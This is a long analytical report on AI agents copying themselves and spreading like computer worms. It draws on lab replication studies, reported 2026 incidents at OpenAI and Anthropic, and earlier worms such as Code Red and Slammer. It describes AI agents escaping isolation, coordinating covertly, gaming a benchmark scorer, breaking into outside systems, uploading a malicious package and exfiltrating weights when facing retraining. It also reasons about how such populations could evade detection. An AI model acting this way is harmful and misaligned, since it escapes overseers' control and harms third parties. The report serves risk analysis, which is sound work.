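If every attempt succeeds, the doubling time equals τ. If one in three succeeds, it is about 2.4 times as long. (This version counts growth in whole rounds, so it gives somewhat longer times than the continuous formula in the population models.)

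| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's simulator: 13,000 copies in 12 hours | 53 minutes | Unlimited targets |
| Palisade's chain: 54 minutes per hop, 33% success | 2.2 hours | Targets supplied, no losses |
| Toronto worm: 20.4 machines in seven days | 1.6 days | Steady growth from one machine |
| Toronto worm, with growth leveling off at 33 machines | 1.2 days | Logistic growth |
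| Anthropic: 28 to 51 hours to set up a smaller model | 1.2 to 2.1 days | Every setup succeeds, no search or break-in |
| Anthropic: the same times, 45% success | 2.2 to 4 days | No search or break-in |

The first estimate comes from a simulator that Palisade published with its study. Growing from one copy to 13,000 in 12 hours requires about 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. That is almost exactly the time per hop in the real chain, so the simulator's result is roughly what would happen if every copy succeeded every time. With the measured success rate, the doubling time is more than twice as long.

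The setup times in the last two rows come from Centrum.cz, which also gives 71 to 150 hours for a larger model. That would mean a doubling time of three to six days even if every setup worked. All these figures fit what Zhou and Freeman expect, which is a doubling time of days.

A population that doubles every 53 minutes reaches 1,000 copies in about nine hours, while one that doubles every 1.6 days takes 16 days.

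None of these numbers predicts how fast a real population would grow. Palisade's figures exclude the time spent searching for targets. If each attempt needed a day of searching first, the doubling time at a 33% success rate would rise from 2.2 hours to 2.5 days, and the speed of copying would hardly matter. Growth would then depend on the supply of suitable machines, and no laboratory test has measured how quickly an agent can find them.

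Losing copies could stop the population from growing. Suppose a copy survives for ten days on average, which is the median time that Palisade cites for companies to detect an intrusion. At a 33% success rate, the population grows only if each attempt takes less than about 3.3 days, including the search for a target. At the 6% rate from the third hop, the limit is about 14 hours. Palisade argues that copies which take 30 to 60 minutes to make would appear faster than people could respond. That holds if targets are plentiful, but if each search takes a week, the population shrinks even when detection takes ten days.

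The Toronto doubling time of 1.6 days depends on the test network, which had a high proportion of vulnerable machines but only 33 of them. The worm must have begun to run out of targets. If its spread followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 33, the early doubling time was about 1.2 days. The worm might keep up that faster rate for much longer on a larger network with the same density of vulnerable machines, but it could spread far more slowly on a better-defended one.

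The Anthropic estimate assumes a replicator that does not exist yet, and it combines results from different models and devices. The researchers call their estimate of speed and reach rough because it draws on one type of gadget and one botnet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), an AFP report.

An AI worm also can't maximize both speed and stealth. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes the signs it would leave, including transfers of several gigabytes to newly infected devices and unusual traffic between machines. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 GB. A connection of one gigabit per second can move that in 16 minutes, but a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would need 13 hours. Slowing the transfers to hide them would lengthen the doubling time further. But large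 model transfers are routine in a data center, so the same traffic would stand out much less there.

### Whether models copy themselves unprompted

In all three 2026 studies, the researchers told the agents to replicate or built them to do so. The studies therefore did not measure how often an agent would copy itself on its own initiative. Other experiments test this by putting models in situations where copying themselves is one of several options.

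*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarizes a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues gave models access to Kubernetes, software for running programs across a cluster of computers. Under operational pressure, more than half of the models tried to replicate. This is worrying for a company that lets agents manage its servers, since an agent might start far more copies than anyone wanted. But starting extra copies of a program is also a normal response to a heavy workload, and Kubernetes is designed to do it. Adding copies inside a cluster the agent already manages is very different from trying to escape its developer.

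In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when they learned that a new model would replace them. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took an opportunity to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

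These results show that models can be inclined to copy themselves in particular circumstances, and the 0.5% control rate suggests that those circumstances matter a great deal. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' scores on the relevant skills rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This suggests that models' ability to replicate has grown much faster than any general inclination to do so. But a low rate per task is less reassuring when companies run agents on millions of tasks, because a single success could start a growing population of copies.

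Refusals are another sign of propensity. Palisade left them out of its success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Opus 4.6 in only 4 of 40. In the tests of the third hop, Qwen3.5-122B refused 327 times out of 421. Counting those refusals as failures lowers the success rate for the third hop from 6% to 1.4%. A copy that refuses to continue makes no further copies, so with an unmodified model, refusals could push the reproduction number below 1. They offer little protection against a deliberate release, because anyone with an open-weight model can remove its safety training.

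A model can spread hostile text without any tendency to copy itself. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a hostile prompt that spread between AI-powered applications, including email assistants. It used the systems that let a model look up stored documents, such as old messages, before writing a reply. If an assistant retrieves a message containing the hostile text and copies that text into its reply, the recipient's assistant may store it and repeat the process. Such a worm could spread as fast as assistants exchange messages.

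### How far the results carry over to real networks

Most critics of these studies say the targets were too easy, which the researchers also acknowledge. This matters a lot for Palisade's 81% success rate, because a run needs both a break-in and a working installation. If Opus 4.6 could break into only one in a hundred real servers, its overall success rate would be at most 1%.

The easiness of the targets matters less for the trend. Casanova-Mazet, an outside commentator in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered the improvement within a year the new finding. That seems right, because the skills that improved, moving a model and getting it to run, are much the same on an easy target as on a hard one. Easy break-ins made it possible to measure those skills. But the trend doesn't show how quickly agents are getting better at attacking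 well-defended systems.

Weak targets are more realistic for household devices. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard and the University of Toronto, told Scripps News that manufacturers make these devices much more cheaply than phones and computers, and that owners often can't patch them. People fix a home router, he said, by throwing it away and buying a new one. Some TV boxes leave the factory with the kind of open access that Anthropic's test assumed, though the test was still a best case for the worm.

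Schneier also said that AI would bring unprecedented speed and scale to attacks on such devices. The worm that Zhou and Freeman describe doesn't fit his claim about speed, because it needs days to set up each copy. Its advantage would be its ability to work out how to use unfamiliar devices, while conventional malware depends on methods its developers prepared in advance.

Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told AFP that Anthropic's results were unsurprising and matched similar recent work, but that nobody had independently verified them. He considered people using AI to improve their hacking a bigger current threat than AI systems going rogue. The experiments are consistent with that view, since people had set up the agents to spread.

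### Could small models do it by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman project that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 in their ability to complete the sequence. That would require a model with 30 billion parameters to do what took a model about 25 times as large in October. They expect that small replicators may be possible soon afterward.

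The first part of this projection looks plausible, and in one sense it had already come true. In May, Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, completed Palisade's whole sequence in 16 of 48 runs and then made three hops in a row. Anthropic's test was easier because it left out the break-in, but it was harder in other ways. The agent had to repeat the cycle across eight devices, whereas Palisade split each hop between two agents so that the second could start with an empty working memory. The Toronto study also suggests that good supporting software can make up for a small model's weaknesses. If small models fail in one setup, that is therefore poor evidence that they would fail in another.

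Small models are also improving from one version to the next. Qwen3.5-35B took control of Palisade's target in 36% of runs, and its successor, with the same number of parameters, did so in 81%. The older model never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while the newer one did in 4 of 31. The difference in copying is less certain, because if the two models were equally good, the newer one would still get all four successes about 9% of the time.

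Building a worm that spreads between real TV boxes is much harder. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a data-center chip with 80 GB of memory, and Palisade notes that a model of its size can also run on a high-end gaming computer. A TV box has at most 4 GB. The worm's model must either fit on one box, which makes it less capable, or run across many boxes, which makes it extremely slow and leaves it vulnerable if one is switched off.

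A home experiment eight days after Anthropic's post gives some idea of what one cheap device can run. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. One informal trial is weak evidence, and the model was much smaller than those Anthropic tested. But an agent that makes this kind of mistake with three devices is unlikely to complete a long installation on unfamiliar hardware.

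Small models may therefore reach GLM-5.2's level in the simplified test by the end of the year, but self-sustaining spread across household devices by then seems unlikely. Gaming computers and small company servers are a more immediate concern, since they can run models that have already completed the full sequence. A better test of the projection would use a model below 30 billion parameters that runs on the devices it infects, under their normal security settings, and finds its own targets. The test should also continue for enough generations to show whether each copy makes more than one new copy before the owner switches off the device.

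## Incidents involving AI agents on real networks

Laboratory tests don't measure whether agents attack other systems without being told to, or how quickly people notice and stop them. Both affect whether an AI population grows, and incidents on real networks provide some evidence about them. The largest incident is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Published reports describe it in enough detail to trace how the group of attacking agents grew.

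### How the Hugging Face attack grew

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a particular software flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages on a server meant only to supply software packages.

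METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the group formed. An agent posted the first message on the main message board on the evening of July 8. The number of agents that had posted reached 53 after three hours and 76 after six. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part.

The group grew from one agent to 53 in three hours, doubling about every 31 minutes. At that rate, about 2,800 agents would have posted by the sixth hour. Only 23 joined in the second three hours, a doubling time of nearly six hours. The group probably ran short of agents that had a reason to look for it. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved, so agents with solvable tasks mostly stayed away. Even when it reached 1,200 agents, the group included at most 6% of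 those OpenAI had launched.

Much of the later growth came from OpenAI, which launched more agents on July 10 and 11. Many of these also found the board. An ecologist would call this immigration, because the new agents came from outside and the existing ones did not create them.

The attack spread quickly through the group. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents left their other work to join. The share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% that day, and about 700 agents eventually joined.

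According to OpenAI, they took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access in several of the company's computing clusters. They ran commands on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, though METR thinks that some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, about two days after the first intrusion and before OpenAI had noticed that its agents were attacking anyone.

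### How long detection took

OpenAI's own account contains several earlier chances to stop the agents:

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent posts the first message on an earlier board | An internal team sees an agent using the board around May 26 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to agents using a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
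| July 4–5 | Agents' activity crashes the package server | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool raises another alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests within six hours |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |

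The alert that led to the shutdown came eight days after the break-in began. The June 27 alert is more worrying because staff had already connected it to agents using a message board, yet OpenAI did not permanently shut down the tests until 22 days later. A population that doubled every 1.5 days would grow about 26,000-fold in that time. These agents couldn't multiply, so the delay did much less damage.

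Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the board when they rebuilt the server in early July. Premise 3, that growth outpaces the people trying to respond, can hold even when defenders see the right signal, because they can easily judge it to be minor while the threat is small.

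METR searched about 1,300 agent transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, but none in which an agent did so. Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but few held back for that reason. Developers therefore can't count on some agents in a large group to report the others.

The shutdown took longer than the decision to stop. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but they found and stopped one more version on July 29.

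### Recruitment from a fixed pool

In this incident, the recruitment that Crawley and Tanaka point to drew on agents that OpenAI had created and was paying for. METR found that almost all, and perhaps all, of the agents involved in the attack had started out on ExploitGym tasks. The group had no way to replace them once their budgets ran out or OpenAI stopped the tests, so the incident doesn't show self-sustaining growth.

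The incident is much better evidence for cooperation. One agent's discovery quickly became useful to hundreds of others, as Crawley and Tanaka assume when they let one successful attempt benefit the whole population. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, agents learned how the scoring program worked by arranging for information to reach the board after their own runs ended.

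The group was only partly effective, and it never found the general method of cheating that it was looking for. Agents had worked out the correct answers within hours and could have passed by submitting them. But they believed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. Agents also overwrote each other's work and sometimes ignored their own rules, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

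Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts for METR's account, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attacking group was. The incident also had no comparison group of agents working alone, so it can't be used to estimate the collaboration gain or a critical population size.

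The agents in this incident attacked outside systems although no one had instructed them to, mainly to learn how the benchmark would score them. But many showed little interest in keeping themselves running. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, and one with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early to get information for the others. This fits poorly with Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will protect themselves. Agents could still replicate, because a group that wanted more workers could start new agents even if no single agent cared about its own survival.

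About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI found that serious unauthorized communication between agents had increased during one of this model's training runs. The same behavior might be much rarer in a model trained differently.

The group was also hard to eliminate, even though it couldn't replicate. Rebuilding the package server on July 6 wiped the earlier board, but agents set up a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. The research model had been trained while the earlier board existed, so erasing the messages did not erase what it had learned. In the population models, a population that reaches zero stays at zero, but OpenAI restarted this one each time it launched the model.

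Information left behind by earlier agents had a similar effect. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found credentials and code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. The credentials and code remained usable even when no agent was using them, so counting running agents would not have revealed this risk.

### Anthropic's incidents

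OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organization's real systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to find information hidden on a fictional target.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of propensity than the Hugging Face attack, where agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet.

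In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository for Python programs, believing this was part of a simulation. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The code sent back login credentials from that system and gained access to more of the company's infrastructure.

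The package spread quickly, reaching 15 systems in an hour, but this growth differs from replication because all 15 got it from the same source. Another hour online at the same rate would have added about 15 more. A single upload to a popular repository can still be very damaging, even without further growth, because it gives an attacker access to many systems at once.

The laboratory replication tests left out the search for targets, but another incident gives a rare hint of how long it might take. An internal research model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into one company's application. If checking each target took a second, the search would have taken two and a half hours. That would only modestly delay a population that otherwise doubles in days, but it would more than double the time of Palisade's 54-minute hops. One case can't establish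 a typical rate, and an agent needs more than access to an application to run a copy of itself. The model also stopped on its own after identifying the system as unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic was slow to discover the three incidents. The earliest happened in April, about three months before the review. Anthropic reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

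The review missed some runs, which shows that a developer can overlook a break-in even when it keeps complete records and is actively searching them. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic identified another set of runs in which Claude had internet access and found a fourth incident. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

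### From test rates to deployment

AISI found a much higher rate of unwanted behavior when it tested agents with live internet access. In 10 of its 122 runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 4.5% to 14%, because there were so few runs.

Anthropic reported a much lower rate of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of the gap probably exists because AISI counted unsanctioned actions, which can be fairly minor, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organizations. Anthropic's figure also covers only the incidents that its first search found.

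Neither rate applies directly to ordinary use, because tests of hacking skill give agents a reason to attack things, and developers often switch off safeguards during these tests. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. The next table shows the expected number of affected runs per million at different rates.

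| Rate | Affected runs per million |
|---|---|
| AISI's tests, 8.2% | 82,000 |
| The same rate reduced 100-fold, 0.082% | 820 |
| Anthropic's first review, 0.0043% | 43 |

Companies run so many agents that even the lowest of these rates would produce incidents regularly. The rate could also rise as customers give agents longer tasks, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task.

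The harm from these incidents depends on how much the agents reproduce afterward. Suppose each of the 43 runs in the last row founded a population of agents. With a reproduction number of 0.9, each population would average ten members in total, including the founder, before dying out. With a reproduction number of 1.5, each would have a one-in-three chance of lasting, so at least one would almost certainly survive. In the first case, reducing the rate of bad behavior reduces the harm roughly in proportion. In the second, it helps much less unless the rate falls so far that there are hardly any founders.

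Multiplying a rate by the number of runs also assumes that incidents are independent, but they often aren't. Four of Anthropic's six runs affected the same organization, and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were responding to messages on one board. A company could therefore complete hundreds of thousands of runs without trouble and then have hundreds go wrong in one weekend, which would be hard to predict from the average rate.

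### What the incident record leaves out

Most known cases come from organizations that looked for them and were willing to publish what they found. Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and found the fourth because it was preparing records for an outside reviewer. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report, and criminals who run their own agents don't share any records they keep.

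The number of disclosed incidents is a lower limit on the total, and the disclosed cases are unrepresentative. Most of them happened during tests of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced, so they are better evidence of how agents act under unusual pressure to break into systems than of how they act when answering customers' emails. An increase in disclosures could mean that agents are behaving worse, or that more companies are checking.

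Victims see only part of what happened. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but could not tell which model it used. Hugging Face and OpenAI established the connection by comparing credentials and server names. If the agents had been running on servers rented under a false name, Hugging Face might have had no one to make that comparison with.

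None of the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents produced an AI population that sustained itself outside its operator's control, and in October 2026 Crawley and Tanaka still described population takeoff as unobserved. The slower such a population would grow, the less reassuring this is. One that started from a single agent a month ago and doubled every 1.5 days would now have about a million members. It would need enormous computing power and would probably be attacking or defrauding many organizations, so somebody should have noticed. One that doubled every five days would have only 64 members, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary customers of a cloud provider.

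The lack of a confirmed case is thus good evidence against a fast-growing population that has existed for more than a few weeks, but weak evidence against a slow-growing or recent one, and even weaker evidence against one that stays small on purpose. Anthropic's incidents suggest that such a population could easily be missed, since the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach learned about the break-ins from Anthropic.

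## What earlier computer worms show about spread, limits and damage

Researchers have measured several ordinary computer worms, which carry no AI model, as they grew exponentially on the internet. These measurements are the closest available record of the process that the population models describe. The worms also help test premise 4, because the largest ones were not the most harmful.

The first worms were meant to be useful. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown recount how two researchers at Xerox wrote worms in 1982 for jobs such as posting announcements, and how such work ended once people realized the damage a malfunctioning worm could do. At 18:00 on November 2, 1988, Robert Morris released a 99-line worm onto the internet. By 00:34 the next morning, copies of the worm were using up the resources of computers across the United States, and a Harvard user had warned others that a virus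 might be loose.

### Fitting a growth curve to Code Red

Code Red, which appeared on July 12, 2001, attacked Microsoft's web server software. Each copy generated a list of random internet addresses and tried to break into the machines at those addresses. But a programming mistake gave every copy the same list, so new copies mostly attacked machines that older copies had already tried. This version spread slowly and never infected many machines. On July 19 someone released a version that used the same break-in method but gave each copy its own list. That one correction made the worm's growth exponential, and it infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

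Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modeled the second version. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start. Later, a fraction a of the vulnerable machines it finds already have the worm, so it adds only K × (1 − a) per hour. This gives the logistic equation:

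da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Its solution is:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues matched this curve to their count of infected addresses with K at 1.6 per hour, T at 16:00 UTC and 360,000 vulnerable machines. At 14:00, for example, t − T is −2 hours, so a is 1/(1 + e^3.2), or 3.9%, which is about 14,100 machines. The table compares this curve with exponential growth that never slows.

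| Time (UTC) | Infected machines, logistic curve | Infected machines, exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 24 | 24 |
| 12:00 | 597 | 598 |
| 14:00 | 14,100 | 14,700 |
| 15:00 | 60,500 | 72,700 |
| 16:00 | 180,000 | 360,000 |
| 17:00 | 299,500 | 1.8 million |
| 18:00 | 345,900 | 8.8 million |

The curves are almost identical until 14:00, but by 16:00 one is half as high as the other. The worm worked as well as before, but more and more of the machines it found were already infected.

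The logistic curve peaks at 2,400 new infections a minute, compared with a measured peak of just over 2,000. Staniford and colleagues used different data, the hourly number of attacks on one site, and got a similar K of 1.8. The match at the top of the curve is less impressive, because the total of 360,000 comes from the outbreak itself. At noon, with about 600 machines infected, nobody could have worked out the ceiling from the growth so far.

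Comparing a worm's growth rate with that of an earlier outbreak can help estimate how many machines are vulnerable. Code Red stopped spreading in July, as its code instructed, and started again on August 1. That morning, Staniford (2001), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, estimated that each infected machine was finding 0.75 others per hour, which suggested that about 45% as many machines were vulnerable as in July. But when Moore and colleagues checked samples of the infected machines, they found that only 32% had the patch before the worm returned, which would leave 68% vulnerable. The growth rate quickly indicated that the second outbreak would be slower, but gave only a rough estimate of how many machines remained vulnerable.

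### Where growth stopped

Code Red came close to running out of targets. Staniford and colleagues found that the number of copies had stopped rising a few hours before the worm shut itself off. Owners had patched or disconnected some machines by then, but too few to change the course of the outbreak.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on January 25, 2003, ran into a different limit, the capacity of the networks it used to spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson et al., 2003) reports that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. The worm fit in a single 404-byte packet. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, but Slammer could send packets as fast as the connection allowed, averaging about 4,000 per second from each machine early on. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have sent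 300 million packets per second. The actual total leveled off at about 55 million per second after three minutes because the worm had filled the networks.

The usual figure for Slammer's doubling time, 8.5 seconds, comes from Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. They also estimate that each infected machine infected about seven others per minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. But newly infected machines started attacking at once, so on the logistic model the number of infected machines would have doubled in about six seconds. Their 37-minute figure for Code Red likewise seems to be the time one machine took to infect another, and the doubling time was about 26 minutes.

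Congestion slowed Slammer but didn't save many machines. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards, but by then it had already infected almost every machine it could.

Defenders had months to respond to Conficker, which began attacking Windows computers in November 2008. They stopped its author from using it but did not stop it from spreading. Infected machines looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day, and the author needed to register only one. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how security companies and researchers worked together to register or block all 250. The author then released a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. The defenders still kept control of most of the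 network.

The worm itself went on spreading. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used six years of records from the servers that defenders had set up at those web addresses. In most of the 62 countries they studied, infections followed a logistic curve until around the end of 2010, when the worm seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. After that, infections in the median country fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after it appeared.

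Conficker infections therefore rose and fell exponentially, but the fall was much slower. An AI population on neglected machines could also last for years. But a worm that plans its own attacks would not need instructions from its author, so blocking contact between them would not neutralize it.

### Infected machines and financial losses

Even the number of infected machines is uncertain, because researchers usually count internet addresses and many machines change theirs often. Moore and colleagues saw Code Red attacks from about two million addresses in the first half of August 2001, but from no more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Estimates for Conficker a year after its release ranged from 5 to 13 million machines, and one security company put the peak at 15 million.

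Loss estimates are even harder to compare, because they measure different things. The firm Computer Economics estimated that recovery from Code Red and its successor, Code Red II, cost $2.6 billion, which is about $7,200 per machine for 359,000 machines. For Conficker, the most concrete figure is the $72 million that a criminal ring took by selling fake antivirus software. That would be about $7 per machine for ten million machines, a thousandth of the Code Red figure.

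But the $72 million is only what criminals earned and excludes the cost of cleanup. If cleaning each machine cost only $50, cleaning ten million would cost $500 million. The $72 million also probably includes sales unrelated to Conficker. Close to a million people bought the fake software, but the version of the worm that installed it had reached only about a million machines. Conficker could account for all the sales only if nearly every owner of those machines had paid for the software.

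Such errors alone can't explain the contrast with NotPetya. NotPetya, a 2017 worm that left the data on infected computers unrecoverable, caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which cites the journalist Andy Greenberg. Even if that estimate were three times too high, the damage would be more than 40 times the fake antivirus ring's income. Losing its data can stop a company from operating, whereas most computers infected with Conficker kept working.

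The choice of target can matter as much as what a worm does to the machines it infects. Mirai, a 2016 worm, took over weak devices such as home routers and cameras. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* describes how Mirai's operators used these devices to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic, which also disrupted Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter became unavailable to many users in the United States and Europe. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in revenue, a figure that excludes losses at the many other companies that depended on Dyn.

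Criminal networks of infected computers also differ in how heavily their operators use them. eWeek's *Conficker* reports that a network called Rustock sent 32.8% of all spam from an estimated 1.6 to 2.4 million machines. The Conficker network was several times larger but sent far less spam.

A worm can also do harm simply by spreading. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the traffic it generated led to canceled flights, failed cash machines and trouble at an emergency call center near Seattle. AI agents that filled a company's servers with copies of themselves could unintentionally cause similar disruption.

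So size is a poor predictor of harm, which weakens premise 4. A network of ten million machines can still be dangerous, though. Conficker's author could have sent the infected machines far more destructive instructions, and experts disagreed at the time about why that hadn't happened. Some of the people The Rendon Group interviewed for its report, finished in 2010, suggested that the publicity had scared the author off, that the author was waiting for a buyer, or that Conficker was a diversion. A large network gives whoever controls it more options, and the harm depends on how that person or AI system uses it.

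If a worm could reason, the harm it did might depend more closely on how many machines it infected. People who write ordinary worms mostly have to decide in advance what every copy will do. An AI agent could read the files on each machine and decide whether to steal money, demand a ransom or look for a route to a more valuable system, so each additional machine would be more likely to yield something worth taking.

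### What would change if a worm could reason

For a worm that picks addresses at random, K is the number of addresses it tries per hour multiplied by the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine. In one minute, Slammer tried about 240,000 addresses and infected seven machines, a success rate of roughly one in 34,000. Palisade's AI agents succeeded about one time in three but took almost an hour per attempt. An AI worm would thus make far fewer attempts, but each would be much more likely to succeed.

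So far, speed is a weak reason to fear AI worms more than ordinary ones. Palisade's agents had an estimated doubling time of 2.2 hours, about five times as long as Code Red's, even though the researchers gave them their targets.

The stronger reason is that they could attack more kinds of machines. Suppose 20 different flaws each affect 1% of machines, independently of one another. A worm that can exploit only one flaw can reach 1% of machines, and a patch for that flaw stops it. A worm that can exploit all 20 can reach 18%, and the same patch only reduces this to 17%. Nimda, released in September 2001, was an early step in this direction and persisted for months. Staniford and colleagues describe at least five methods it used to spread, including email, shared folders and the hidden access that Code Red II had left on machines it infected.

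Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that adaptability is not new. Mirai already ran on many kinds of devices, but people had to prepare a version for each kind of processor. AI could take over that work, and he expects this to change the economics of attack and defense rather than create new kinds of attack. That may understate the change, because if preparing an attack on an unusual device takes almost no effort, devices that were too rare to be worth attacking become targets too.

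An AI worm could also reduce the time defenders have at the start. A worm that picks targets at random spends a large part of its total time finding the first few thousand machines. On the Code Red curve, growing from one machine to 10,000 takes 5.8 hours, and reaching 90% of all vulnerable machines takes only another 3.6. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could skip the slow part by compiling a list of likely targets before releasing the worm. Each copy would then hand half of its remaining list to the next. AI agents could quietly compile such a list for weeks. Having the list would also remove much of the search time that might otherwise slow an AI population's growth.

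A tiny worm with a complete list of vulnerable machines could spread almost instantly. In *The math behind Flash Worms*, Granneman cites a 2004 simulation in which a worm like Slammer reached 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. An AI worm would be far slower if it had to copy its model to each machine. The 119 GB model from Palisade's test is about 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet, and sending it to 75,000 machines would require transferring 8.9 million gigabytes. Few of those machines would have a chip that could run it.

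A model is also hard to hide. Conficker limited its use of the processor and the network so that owners wouldn't notice it, but a language model can occupy an entire AI chip while running. Bailey expects a real AI worm to install on most devices only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere. This would make the worm smaller and harder to notice, but it would need the kind of communication channel that defenders blocked in Conficker. Attackers could spread the models over many machines so that no single machine was essential, as in the Toronto worm, but each of those machines would still be a conspicuous target.

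### Whether defenders gain as much from AI

If each infected machine infects K others per hour at the start, defenders can stop a worm's growth by disinfecting or disconnecting machines within 1/K hours on average. The table applies this to two ordinary worms and two laboratory estimates for AI.

| Worm | Doubling time | Average time within which defenders must act |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 6 seconds | 9 seconds |
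| Code Red | 26 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Palisade's chain, with targets supplied | 2.2 hours | About 3 hours |
| Toronto worm | 1.6 days | 2.3 days |

No human team could have acted within nine seconds, and the researchers who studied Slammer concluded that only automatic defenses could limit such a worm. A company might find and isolate infected machines within two days, especially if it had AI agents watching its network. AI worms spreading at the slower speeds seen in the laboratory are therefore easier to contain than the worms of the early 2000s, if defenders notice them promptly.

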